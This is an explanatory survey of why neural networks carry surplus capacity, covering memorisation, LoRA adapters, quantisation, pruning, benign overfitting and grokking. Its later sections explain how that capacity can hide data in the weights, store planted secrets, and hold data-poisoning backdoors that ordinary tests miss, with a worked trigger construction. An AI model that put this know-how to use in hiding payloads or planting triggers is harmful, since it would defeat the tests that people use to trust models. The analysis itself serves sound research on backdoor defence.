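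A model can also fill up with useless material. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. For useful facts that came up 100 times, storage fell by a factor of 20 compared with training without the junk. With a special token in front of the useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2. For facts that came up 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3, even without the token. A large part of a model's storage could therefore hold material that no test covers.

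### Fine-tuning as the opposite case

Fine-tuning datasets often contain only a few thousand examples. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

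*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) uses the random-string method to measure how much adapters store. On a small base model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. Storage also reached a plateau, as an adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits from a set of 2,048 strings and 653,000 bits from a set four times as large. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest type of adapter stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped.

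How much an adapter can store depends on its placement as well as its size. Transformer layers contain attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each position in the text separately. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on the small model's MLP blocks stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on its attention parts. What the frozen model had learned made little difference. Adapters stored slightly more on a base with random weights than on a trained one, once Tan and colleagues had added a single trainable number to scale the output.

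Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, and that at 2 bits each it can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Suppose a company trains it on 3,000 examples with 300-token answers, and the base model needs 3 bits to encode each token. The answers then contain 2.7 million bits in total. The adapter is overparameterised in the strict sense, because it could record every answer word for word using about 3% of its capacity.

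Ordinary fine-tuning may use far less than that. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. They measured how much better it compressed its training answers than comparable unseen answers, and corrected for chance differences between the two sets. The adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for more than 20,000 times as much. The task required little storage, however, because the base model already solved 77% of such additions.

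### Does longer training use up the slack?

If a model fills up during training, its weights should need more precision as training goes on, and rounding them should do more damage. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in models with 30 to 220 million parameters, which they trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then quantised. The increase in loss from rounding grew roughly with the ratio of training tokens to parameters. For small models with very long training, more data made the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that more training data may pack more information into the weights, which makes any disturbance more harmful.

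Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found the same trend in the Pythia models, which have published snapshots from many points in their training. They quantised more than 1,500 snapshots of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and fitted the formula

extra loss ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight. According to this formula, ten times as many tokens multiply the damage by 3.4, and ten times as many parameters divide it by 1.7. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by almost 5.

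Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, 2025) reply that much of this effect comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the damage from quantisation stayed almost level until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply.

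Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues checked this by training their own model with 160 million parameters. They kept the learning rate constant, branched off separate runs after different amounts of data, and lowered the rate to finish each one. Quantisation did about the same damage to all the finished models, although the runs ranged from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison. When the learning rate fell gradually throughout training, the damage grew with the amount of data, as in the original comparison. When the rate stayed constant and fell only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and did not grow in one with 160 million.

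They explain the jump by the shape of the loss around the final weights. As the learning rate falls, training settles where the loss curves upwards more sharply, so a rounding error of the same size raises the loss more. This explanation weakens the case that more data by itself fills a model up, at least for the larger models, but it does not show that slack stays constant. The loss on unseen text also drops while the learning rate falls, so training may start to rely on fine differences between weights in this phase.

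Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that they knew were near the limit of how much knowledge they could store. These models held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Storing the weights in 8 bits did not reduce that amount, but storing them in 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. General-purpose language models often show much less damage from 4-bit rounding. This may be a sign that they use less of their capacity, although recalling thousands of arbitrary facts is a harsher test than predicting ordinary text.

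### Crowded and still prunable

A network may need to represent far more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French" or "this name belongs to a river". The usual explanation of how they all fit is superposition, in which each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap.

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the results. When only the first feature is active, its reading is 1 and the others are −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so all three are correct. When the first two features are active together, their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works as long as features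 are rarely active together.

A network with more neurons can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Basareh and colleagues cite. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64. This geometric result does not guarantee that training will arrange features this way, but small artificial networks do learn similar arrangements, including the network in the previous section that represents six features in two dimensions.

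A crowded network of this kind can lose many neurons before its answers change. Suppose each feature is a random pattern of equal strength over 1,000 neurons, and 50 other features are active at the same time. The reading for the wanted feature is 1, and the interference from the others is typically about 0.22. Deleting 500 neurons at random cuts the reading to 0.5, but it also cuts the interference to about 0.16, so the signal falls from 4.5 to 3.2 times the strength of the interference. Most readings will still be correct, and the first to fail will be those for weak features and for features that happen to overlap heavily with others. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that a random subset of neurons preserves the main variation in a layer but loses finer detail.

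A network can also look prunable because a test uses little of what the network stores. The clearest case is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, though it used only 8.8% of them for any one token. More than nine-tenths of the weights can therefore be idle on a given token and still store facts needed for other tokens.

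### What else the weights can carry

A model's unused storage, such as surplus precision in its weights, can hold unrelated data. If rounding every weight from 16 bits to 8 leaves performance unchanged, someone who has the file can encode other data in changes to the weights that are smaller than the rounding error. At one bit per weight, a model with eight billion parameters could carry a gigabyte of hidden data. Its answers would hardly change, and only someone who knew how to read the encoding would find the data. An owner could also use the surplus precision to store a mark that identifies the file, although rounding the weights would probably destroy it.

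An owner can also put the mark in the model's behaviour by training it to give agreed answers to secret prompts. Anyone who can prompt the model can then check for the mark without having the file. Li mentions a 2025 study by Nasery and colleagues that placed 24,576 such fingerprints in one model, where they persisted after fine-tuning. Even at 100 bits each, they would take up less than a ten-thousandth of an eight-billion-parameter model's storage.

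Tan and colleagues planted secrets in a fine-tuning dataset to see whether an adapter would store them. The main task was to read one field from an invented personnel record in the prompt. The dataset also included questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose random answers appeared nowhere else. With standard fine-tuning on the correct answers, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. An eight-digit number contains 26.4 bits, of which the adapter stored 4.5 when the number appeared once in the dataset and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

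On new questions about personnel records, the same adapters were 100% accurate, so testing the intended task did not reveal the secrets. Tan and colleagues also trained adapters with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Those adapters stored none of the secrets, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret answer and so was almost never rewarded for one.

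A small addition, such as a secret answer to one odd question, needs very little storage. If a model with eight billion parameters had used 99.9% of its storage, it would still have nearly 29 million bits free, enough for about a million eight-digit numbers. Training a model on more data until it is almost full would therefore not by itself keep such additions out. A backdoor that changes the response to many different inputs would need much more storage, and how many poisoned documents it takes to plant one is a separate question.

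## Why training leaves a surplus, and why the surplus can generalise

Developers could avoid much of the surplus by training smaller networks, but small networks are harder to train. Suppose a network has one input x, and its output is the sum of ReLU(wx) over its hidden neurons, each with its own weight w. The right answer is 2x, and every training input is positive. One neuron with a weight of 2 would be enough. But if that neuron's weight starts below zero, its output and gradient are zero on every training input, so the weight never changes. With ten neurons and random initial weights, the chance that all ten start below zero is about one in a thousand.

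Training adjusts the weights that started above zero until they add up to 2. The finished network has ten neurons, although one could do the job. The neurons that started below zero keep their initial weights and become active only on negative inputs, which the training data do not contain. The extra neurons made training likely to succeed, and some of them remain as untested surplus.

### Width makes training easier

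For a related reason, width makes large networks easier to train. In a very wide network, so many weights contribute to the output that each one has to change only slightly during training. For such small changes, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, and a linear model with a squared loss has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) summarises research showing that gradient descent in this setting quickly finds weights that fit the training data exactly, though the paper describes the setting as somewhat unrealistic.

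Song and Ye measured how much faster larger models memorise. They trained small transformers on random labels and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until training accuracy reached 99%. The count depended mainly on f, the share of the model's storage that the labels would fill, and it followed the formula

epochs ≈ 12 × e^(11f).

A model needs about 3,100 epochs of training if the data would fill half its capacity. A model five times as large, where the same data would fill only a tenth of the capacity, needs about 37. Each epoch takes more computation in the larger model, but training it still takes far less computation overall.

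If the surplus mainly helps training, a smaller network might do equally well with the right starting point. Frankle and Carbin tested this in their 2019 lottery ticket experiments. They trained an image classifier, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again. The remaining subnetwork often matched the full network's accuracy closely with less than a fifth of the weights. The same subnetwork learned less well when it started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets, because a large network contains so many combinations of connections and initial weights that a few are likely to train well by chance.

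Their method finds a winning ticket only after the large network has finished training. So although the experiments show that most of the weights were unnecessary, a developer cannot use the method to choose which ones to leave out at the start.

A stronger version of the idea involves no weight training. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ramanujan and colleagues searched networks with random weights for subnetworks that already classified photographs fairly well. The best ones kept about half of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues suggested that this is because there are more possible subnetworks of that size than of any other. With ten weights, for example, there are 252 ways to keep five but only ten ways to keep one.

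### Why some layers contribute little

Surplus depth has a more specific cause in the way transformers combine their layers. Let x be the running vector and F a sublayer, either attention or MLP. Most current language models use an arrangement called Pre-LN:

new x = x + F(LN(x)),

where LN (layer normalisation) rescales a vector to a standard length. Nothing rescales the running vector itself, so it tends to grow. Suppose every sublayer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The second addition turns the running vector by 45°, but the 64th turns it by only about 7°. Later sublayers receive only the direction, since normalisation removes the length, so a late addition makes less difference to them than an early one. Gromov and colleagues' angle-based pruning would therefore tend to pick late layers.

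The original transformer used the opposite order, Post-LN, which normalises after the addition:

new x = LN(x + F(x)).

This prevents the growth but makes deep models hard to train. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, calculate that the gradient along the main path shrinks by a factor of about √2 at each sublayer on its way back to the early layers. Over 64 sublayers that is a factor of 2³², or about four billion, so the early layers would hardly learn. Pre-LN solves this because a gradient passes through an addition unchanged.

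Chen and Wei propose a third arrangement, called Keel:

new x = LN(αx + F(LN(x))),

where α is the total number of sublayers. With 64 sublayers, the gradient along the main path keeps about 99% of its size. Keel models trained stably with more than 1,000 sublayers and outperformed Pre-LN models at every depth from 64 to 1,024. If another arrangement gets more out of the same depth, then weak late layers are at least partly a product of the design, and they do not prove that language needs only a few layers of processing.

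A small change to the running vector is also weak evidence that a layer is idle. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the running vectors at every pair of layers in sixteen language models. They converted the similarities into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all the vectors are alike and equals the number of layers, L, if they are unrelated. They calculated that a model in which every layer added something entirely new, in the sense of the perpendicular additions above, would score only 2L/(L + 1), because each running vector contains all the earlier additions. This score is always below 2, and is 1.94 for a 32-layer model.

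Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below this reference value. The shortfall was 24% for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to correlation between the layers' additions, so the additions do partly repeat one another. They warn against concluding that the models waste most of their depth, because even perfectly diverse additions would give a score below 2. In the OLMo-2 models, the shortfall was present at the first saved checkpoints after initialisation and stayed near 40% through five trillion tokens of training, so training on more data did not make the layers' running vectors more distinct.

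### Do networks expand to fill the room they have?

A wide network could learn the same compact solution as a narrow one and leave its other weights unused. Schoots and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained classifiers of different widths, then deleted the smallest 2% of weights in each layer, tested the network, and repeated until validation accuracy had dropped by 5%. They did not retrain the networks between steps, because they wanted to measure the solution each network had learned rather than the smallest network that could perform the task.

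For simple networks that read handwritten digits, all trained to the same loss, the results were:

| Width relative to the standard network | Total weights | Share needed | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 71% | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 51% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43% | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32% | 622,000 |

The widest network needed 32% of its weights, which is more than twice the total number in the standard network. It would have needed only 6% if it had used as many weights as the standard network did. In a family of small residual networks for photographs, the share of weights needed stayed between 53% and 55% at every width. Training therefore spreads a solution over much of the network, even when a far smaller network can reach the same loss.

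This fits with Casper and colleagues' finding that wider networks also have more non-prunable units. In these experiments, most of the extra weights took part in the solution although the task did not require them to, so surplus capacity is not always a separate, empty part of the network. Schoots and colleagues tested three explanations, including differences in initial weights and in the functions that wide and narrow networks learn, but none held across all architectures. Deleting the smallest weights is a crude method, since some small weights may matter a great deal, so a better search would probably find smaller cores.

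### Networks that fit random labels

An overparameterised network can fit its training data exactly, including any errors in the labels. Classical theory predicted that this would make it perform badly on new inputs. In this literature, good generalisation always means low error on new inputs from the test distribution, and every guarantee below applies only to such inputs.

The usual theory of generalisation applies to whole classes of models. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it grows with the number of parameters. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, a good fit is unlikely to be luck, so training error and test error must be close. If the class can fit any labelling of the training examples, the theory gives no useful guarantee.

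In 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers are in this position. They replaced the labels of a standard collection of photographs with random ones and trained ordinary convolutional networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, although these labels offered nothing to learn that could help with new pictures. The same kind of network, trained on the true labels, classified new pictures well. A measure of the network's capacity to fit labels is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why only one network generalises. The retrospective essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* credits this experiment with shattering the optimism of researchers who had tried to extend the classical approach to deep networks.

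In another experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, including the random ones, but their accuracy on new pictures declined only gradually as the share of random labels grew.

### Double descent

Fitting the training data exactly is most harmful when a model has only just enough parameters to do it. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size where it can first fit all the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In linear regression, the peak occurs where the number of parameters p equals the number of training examples n.

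In the simplest case, a model with one parameter predicts wx and is trained on one example, whose label is too high by 1 because of noise. To fit the label exactly, training must raise w by 1/x. If x is 0.01, the error in w is 100, and predictions for ordinary inputs, of size around 1, are off by about 100. With a hundred features of typical size 1, training can spread the correction across the weights. The input vector then has length about 10 and is very unlikely to be near zero, so the smallest weight change that fits the label has a length of only about 0.1.

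For independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, there are exact formulas for the average squared error that label noise adds on new inputs. With noise of variance σ², it is σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1. When p is above n + 1, and training picks the smallest weights that fit, it is σ²n/(p − n − 1). For 100 examples this gives:

| Parameters | Error from label noise |
|---|---|
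| 10 | 0.11σ² |
| 50 | 1.0σ² |
| 90 | 10σ² |
| 100 | no finite average |
| 110 | 11σ² |
| 200 | 1.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ² |

The peak therefore occurs because the model has only one way to fit the noise. Beyond the peak it has many, and a preference for small weights selects one that distorts its predictions less.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 as its layers become wider, and traces the phenomenon to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, thirty years before Belkin and colleagues popularised it in machine learning. Belkin and colleagues found it in random forests (collections of decision trees) as well as in neural networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work in which the error has any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learning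 method. So a developer cannot assume that a model past one peak will only improve with size.

### Where the noise goes

To predict well, a model must keep the useful signal while it disperses the noise. With equal variances, the solution with the smallest weights recovers on average only a fraction n/p of the true weight vector. At 10,000 parameters and 100 examples, this is 1%, so the model in the last row of the table has learned almost nothing, even though noise hardly affects it.

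Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this is possible in linear regression. They call exact fitting with near-optimal predictions benign overfitting. Their model is the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest weight vector that fits every training label. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, it is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Gradient descent reaches this solution if all weights start at zero, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recalls.

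Inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ … be the variances in perpendicular directions, in descending order. For the directions after the first k, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks:

r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …).

If all the remaining directions have equal variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. This splits the directions into a few large ones, in which the model can learn, and many small ones. Up to constant factors, the average error from label noise is then

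σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the error from fitting the noise, which is small when the small directions far outnumber the examples. r₀ must also be small compared with n, so that the small directions do not swamp the signal.

For example, suppose the inputs of 1,000 training examples have variance 1 in five directions and 0.00001 in each of a million others, and the right answer depends only on the first five. The small variances add up to 10, so r₀ is 15, far below 1,000. Both r₅ and R₅ are a million. Provided b is below 1,000, k* is 5, and the formula gives σ²(0.005 + 0.001) = 0.006σ².

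The noise does little damage because each label error ends up in its own part of the small directions:

1. In the small directions, each training input has a component with a squared length of about 10. The components of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of typically 0.01.
2. If a label is too high by e, the solution adds about e/10 times that input's own small component to the weights. This changes the prediction for that input by e, so the fit is exact.
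3. On a new input, the same addition changes the prediction by only about 0.001e.
4. A new input receives a thousand such contributions with random signs. Together they come to about 0.032σ, and the square of this is the 0.001σ² in the formula.

In the five large directions, the learned weights are only about 1% too small. If the same total variance were spread over 2,000 small directions instead of a million, the noise would add about 1.0σ², as in the row for 200 parameters in the table above. Benign overfitting in this setting therefore requires a large surplus.

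The result holds only for new inputs from the training distribution. An input whose small component had its usual length but pointed along the stored noise would shift the prediction by about 32σ, a thousand times as much as a typical test input does.

The conditions on the variances can be strict. If the inputs have infinitely many directions whose variances stay fixed as the data grow, those variances must fall off at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Many patterns of variance work if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues also assume that the inputs are built from independent components, which is false even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly. They regard the extension to deep networks as an open problem. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* adds that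 under other rules for choosing among exact fits, such as taking the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, results for normally distributed data can differ greatly from results for other data.

### Duplicated neurons as an average

In some deep networks, extra neurons make predictions more accurate by repeating what other neurons already do. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and set the rest to zero without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random subsets of each size.

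Above a certain size, a subset of neurons did about as well as a complete network of the same width. This size was about 50 neurons for telling odd from even handwritten digits, 100 for recognising ten kinds of object and 200 for a hundred kinds. The full layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons, so they contained roughly ten, five and five groups that could each perform the task alone. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's values almost perfectly from any such group. The small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated, like independent noise.

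Independent errors partly cancel when averaged. If five groups each have an independent error of typical size s, their average has an error of about s/√5, or 0.45s. Doimo and colleagues found that as networks grew wider, the gap between their test error and that of a large ensemble (the combined prediction of 20 separately trained networks) shrank in a similar way, roughly in proportion to 1/√width. The extra neurons duplicated features the network had already learned instead of fitting accidental details of the training set.

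This happened only under certain conditions:

- The network had to fit its training set exactly. In one run, it reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and the groups became complete over the next 20 epochs. Stopping early prevented this.
- Training had to include weight decay. Without it, the groups' errors stayed correlated however long training lasted.
- The network as a whole had to be wide enough. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network produced no copies and did not lower the test error.

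A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet did not meet the first condition. Even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the usual number, it misclassified about 8% of its training pictures, and Doimo and colleagues found no independent groups of neurons. This does not conflict with Nanda and colleagues' results for ResNet50, because their easiest tasks needed far less of the layer. Large language models do not fit their pretraining data exactly either, so this kind of averaging probably explains little about them, except perhaps after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

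### A preference for simple functions

Minimum-norm solutions and duplicated neurons both depend on training being biased towards some exact fits over others. Wilson argues that such biases explain benign overfitting, double descent and the success of large networks, and that older theory already covers these phenomena. He calls the biases soft because they make some functions less likely without ruling any out.

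Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms. The usual way to prevent overfitting is to limit the polynomial to a few terms, but Wilson keeps them all and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of x. The penalty for each term is γʲ times the square of the coefficient of xʲ, with γ above 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on an equal constant term. The model fits a straight line to data that lie on one, but uses the higher powers to fit pure noise exactly. A well-understood model, a polynomial of order 150, thus behaves like the networks in the random-label experiment.

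The formal version gives each possible function h a probability P(h), which must not depend on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. If the trained model compresses to a file of C bits, we can choose P so that ln(1/P) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For 50,000 training pictures and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8 percentage points above its training error. For 10,000 bits, the margin is 26 points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot compress below about 166,000 bits. At that size the margin is 107 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound therefore distinguishes the two cases in the random-label experiment, which the VC dimension could not do.

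Bounds of this kind can be fairly tight. Wilson cites one by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% when classifying ten kinds of object. He also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller ones do. Schoots and colleagues found that wider networks need more of their weights. These two findings seem to conflict but may be compatible, since a layer full of near-copies uses many weights but has a short description.

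It is still uncertain why a larger network should have a stronger bias towards simple functions. Wilson's best guess is that as a network grows, the weight settings that give simple functions may take up a larger share of all the settings that fit the data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made an early version of this argument. Some evidence comes from an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones, so gradient descent cannot be the only source of the bias.

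Critics accept that the bounds are valid but doubt that they explain much. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) studies PAC-Bayes bounds, a closely related family that applies to a random choice among many functions. It proves that most such bounds can be tight only if the probabilities chosen in advance favour functions that fit the data well. Researchers often get good probabilities by training on part of the data. The resulting guarantee is usually close to the one they would get by using the rest as an ordinary test set. The bound confirms that the network generalises but does not explain why networks favour functions that suit real data.

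Zhang and Louis (2025) object in *Position* that many measures of generalisation change when performance does not. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and calculated its path norm, a popular measure based on the size of the weights. Reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to between 100,000 and a million, although the test error barely changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for easy and hard datasets. They argue that the tightest compression bounds have similar failings, so tightness alone is not enough for a bound to explain generalisation.

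Zhang and Louis found that the most successful measure was the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It tracked both the difficulty of the dataset and the effect of adding more examples. This measure also describes a preference that exists before training starts, so their objection leaves Wilson's general idea largely intact and is mainly about how to calculate that preference.

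Neither side's bounds apply outside the test distribution, where two equally simple and equally accurate functions may disagree.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Training that favours simple functions may take a long time to find one. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and found that accuracy on unseen problems could stay low long after the models had learned every training example, and then rise to nearly 100%. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

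Song and Ye studied how grokking, in which a model generalises long after memorising its training problems, depends on model size. Their task was division modulo a prime p, in which numbers wrap around at p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 leaves a remainder of 3. The models trained on half of all the possible problems and were tested on the other half. Many models large enough to memorise their training problems generalised at once, so the capacity to memorise was not enough to cause grokking.

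Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalisation and memorisation. For each model size, they measured how many epochs a model took to solve unseen division problems and how many it took to memorise random labels containing the same amount of information. Smaller models generalised faster than they could memorise, so they showed no delay. As model size increased, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did, and beyond a certain size it came first.

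Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began in all ten runs, though the actual size was typically about 32% smaller than predicted. The same formulas predicted that no model of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. This limit was too low, as there were still five cases at primes between 173 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

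This complicates the claim that larger models tend more strongly towards simple solutions. In these experiments, extra capacity made it easier to reach a memorised table first, and the general method prevailed only with further training. The evidence comes from two-layer transformers trained on a single kind of task, and the predictions must be recalibrated for each training setup. Tests with different depths and initial weights were inconclusive.

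During the delay, the surplus capacity holds a memorised table that fails on half of all division problems. An ordinary test set shows this failure immediately, because the unseen problems come from the same population as the training problems.

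## Room for a second function: the theory of backdoors and excess capacity

A model with a backdoor passes an ordinary test, unlike one that has memorised a table of division problems, because the backdoor's trigger does not occur in the test distribution. Manoj and Blum worked out exactly when a type of model has room for such a second function besides the one its developers want. Their theorems are about an idealised learner, so we also need to compare them with the results of poisoning real networks.

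### What counts as a successful attack

Manoj and Blum consider models that sort inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. The learner chooses a function from a class H, such as all linear classifiers with 1,000 weights. H contains a true classifier h*, which labels every input correctly. The attacker has a set of patch functions, each of which changes an input without changing its correct label. For example, a patch function might add a trigger, such as a special character, to a spam message, which would still be spam.

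The attacker knows the true classifier and the test distribution, and chooses a target label t, a patch function and a number m. The attacker then takes m random inputs whose correct label is not t, patches them, labels them t and adds them to the training set. The learner picks any function in H that makes the fewest training errors, with no preference for small weights or simple functions.

The attack succeeds if it meets three conditions:

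1. Every poisoned example has the wrong label.
2. Some function in H fits every training example, clean and poisoned.
3. However many clean examples there are, the learner's function gives the label t to at least a share 1 − ε of patched inputs from the other class, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With enough clean examples, the learner's function also has low error on the test distribution, so test accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. Surplus capacity matters because a single function in the hypothesis class H has to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. If H had no such function, the training error would stay above zero.

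### Memorisation capacity

The memorisation capacity of H on top of h* is the largest number k for which there are k non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k, no two of them overlapping, with the following property. For each of the 2ᵏ ways to choose labels b₁, …, b_k, the class H contains a function ĥ such that

- ĥ(x) = b_i for every input x in X_i, and
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from the test distribution.

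Each of these sets must have probability zero under the test distribution, because otherwise two functions that label the set differently could not both agree with h* on ordinary data. Memorisation capacity therefore counts only behaviour that no ordinary test set, however large, can reveal. This expresses the second premise of the argument mathematically.

In the three-input classifier, the pictures with a black corner form such a set. They all get a negative score with w₃ = 5 and a positive score with w₃ = −5, while pictures with a grey corner keep their labels, so the capacity is at least 1.

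Memorisation capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension of H. If we take one input from each of the k sets, H can label these k inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least k. The two can be equal, for instance when all the clean data sit at a single point and do not constrain a linear classifier anywhere else. A class with only one function has a memorisation capacity of zero.

Unlike the VC dimension, memorisation capacity depends on the task. The random-label experiments in the previous section showed that networks can fit arbitrary labels instead of the true ones, but a backdoor needs the capacity to fit arbitrary labels in addition to the true ones.

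### One unit of capacity is enough

For an attack, it is not enough that the sets exist, because the attacker must also be able to reach them. Manoj and Blum therefore count only sets that consist of all inputs of one class after one of the available patches. With this restriction, they prove two theorems:

- If the capacity is at least 1, some patch gives a successful attack. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε, however many clean examples the learner has.
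- If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the three conditions.

A capacity of at least 1 guarantees that an attack exists. It means that some function in H labels ordinary inputs correctly and patched inputs as t, so zero training errors are possible and the learner will pick a function that achieves this. By the usual theory of generalisation, a function that makes no errors on enough clean training examples has a low error on new clean inputs. The same theory applies separately to the patched examples, so the function also labels most new patched inputs as t.

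The proof of the other theorem assumes that an attack succeeds. If the patched inputs had a positive probability p under the test distribution, mislabelling most of them would cause a test error of nearly p, and the attack would be detected. Their probability must therefore be zero. The true function and the backdoored one then label these inputs differently but agree on ordinary data, so the capacity must be at least 1.

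A capacity of k allows k backdoors, each with a different trigger, at the same time. A larger capacity therefore permits more backdoors, but the theorem does not imply that any one of them is easier to plant. This counts against the last clause of the argument's conclusion, that good test results are a weaker reason to rely on a network the more surplus capacity it has.

### Fifty dimensions out of a thousand

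Suppose every input is a list of 1,000 numbers, but each clean input is a mixture of the same 50 patterns, so the clean data occupy only 50 dimensions. They never vary in the remaining 950 perpendicular directions. A linear classifier with its boundary through the origin has 1,000 weights and a VC dimension of 1,000. Manoj and Blum prove that its memorisation capacity is at least 1,000 − 50 = 950.

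They construct the backdoored classifier directly. Suppose all clean scores lie between −c and c, and a trigger adds η in one free direction, where clean inputs are zero. Setting the weight in that direction to 2c/η raises the score of every triggered input by 2c, making it positive. A weight of −2c/η makes it negative. Neither weight changes the clean scores. The same construction works in each of the other free directions. The classifier with the black corner is the case of two dimensions out of three.

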